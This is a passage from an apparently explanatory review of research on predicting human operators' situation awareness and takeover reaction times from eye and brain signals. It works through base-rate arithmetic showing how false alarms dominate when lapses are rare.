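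The models would probably be less accurate for a new operator than the table suggests. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged each score with those from neighbouring trials, so consecutive scores shared some of the same answers. They also built and tested the models on different scores from the same people. The predictions could therefore have relied partly on how each person generally scored, which wouldn't be possible for a new operator. Averaging over about six minutes would also hide a brief lapse.

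Smith and colleagues also measured engagement and mind wandering but left those measures out of the paper. Analyzing them alongside the awareness scores could test the links between all three effects in the same people.

Predicting how quickly someone will take over might be more useful than predicting what they know. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used pupil size and eye movements from the five seconds before a takeover to predict drivers' reaction times. Only 108 of their 168 trials were valid for analysis. An alarm based on such predictions would need a safe way to handle periods when the eye data are unusable.

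### What error rates mean over a working day

Serious lapses are rarer at work than in a balanced experiment, so an alarm that was usually right in the experiment can give mostly false warnings at work. Berry and Czarnecki point out that software that monitors drivers has to trade off false alarms against missed lapses.

Suppose a monitor checks a controller once a minute for 500 minutes. In 10 of those minutes, or 2 per cent, the controller has seriously lost track of the traffic. The monitor detects 90 per cent of these minutes and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. These rates are invented and assume a much better detector than the eye-movement classifier in Ficarella's study.

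The monitor would catch 9 of the 10 bad minutes, but also give 49 false alarms in the 490 good ones. The share of alarms that are right is therefore:

9 / (9 + 49) ≈ 16%

The controller would get a false alarm about every ten minutes, and five alarms in six would be false. The table shows how this changes with the quality of the monitor:

| Monitor | Bad minutes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
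|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, with 10% false alarms | 9 | 49 | 16% |
| Detects 90%, with 2% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Detects 56%, with 44% false alarms | 6 | 216 | 3% |
| Two of the first monitor, sounding only when both agree | 8 | 5 | 62% |

The third row shows what 56 per cent accuracy, the best result in Ficarella's study, would mean if the classifier were equally accurate in good and bad minutes. The promising result in the fourth row depends on the two monitors making independent mistakes. Vogl warns that one disturbance can change several signals at once. For example, if the controller turns their head and upsets both the brain recording and the eye tracker, agreement between the two is weak evidence.

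A monitor's alarms are more often correct when the state it detects is more common. If the controller's mind wandered in 30 per cent of the minutes, 79 per cent of the first monitor's alarms would be correct. But many of those correct alarms would still be unnecessary, because people's minds often wander at harmless moments, as those of Casner and Schooler's pilots did.

The acceptable error rate depends on how the system responds. Highlighting an aircraft on a screen does little harm if the alarm is false. Handing a task to a controller who is already busy could do harm, and Vogl argues that detecting a change in the operator doesn't show that intervening will help. Even when the alarm is correct, the right response may be the opposite of adaptive automation's usual one. Smith and colleagues suggest that a system might gradually return tasks as awareness declines, but take tasks over if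 awareness becomes critically low, because an operator who has lost track of events may be about to make a mistake.
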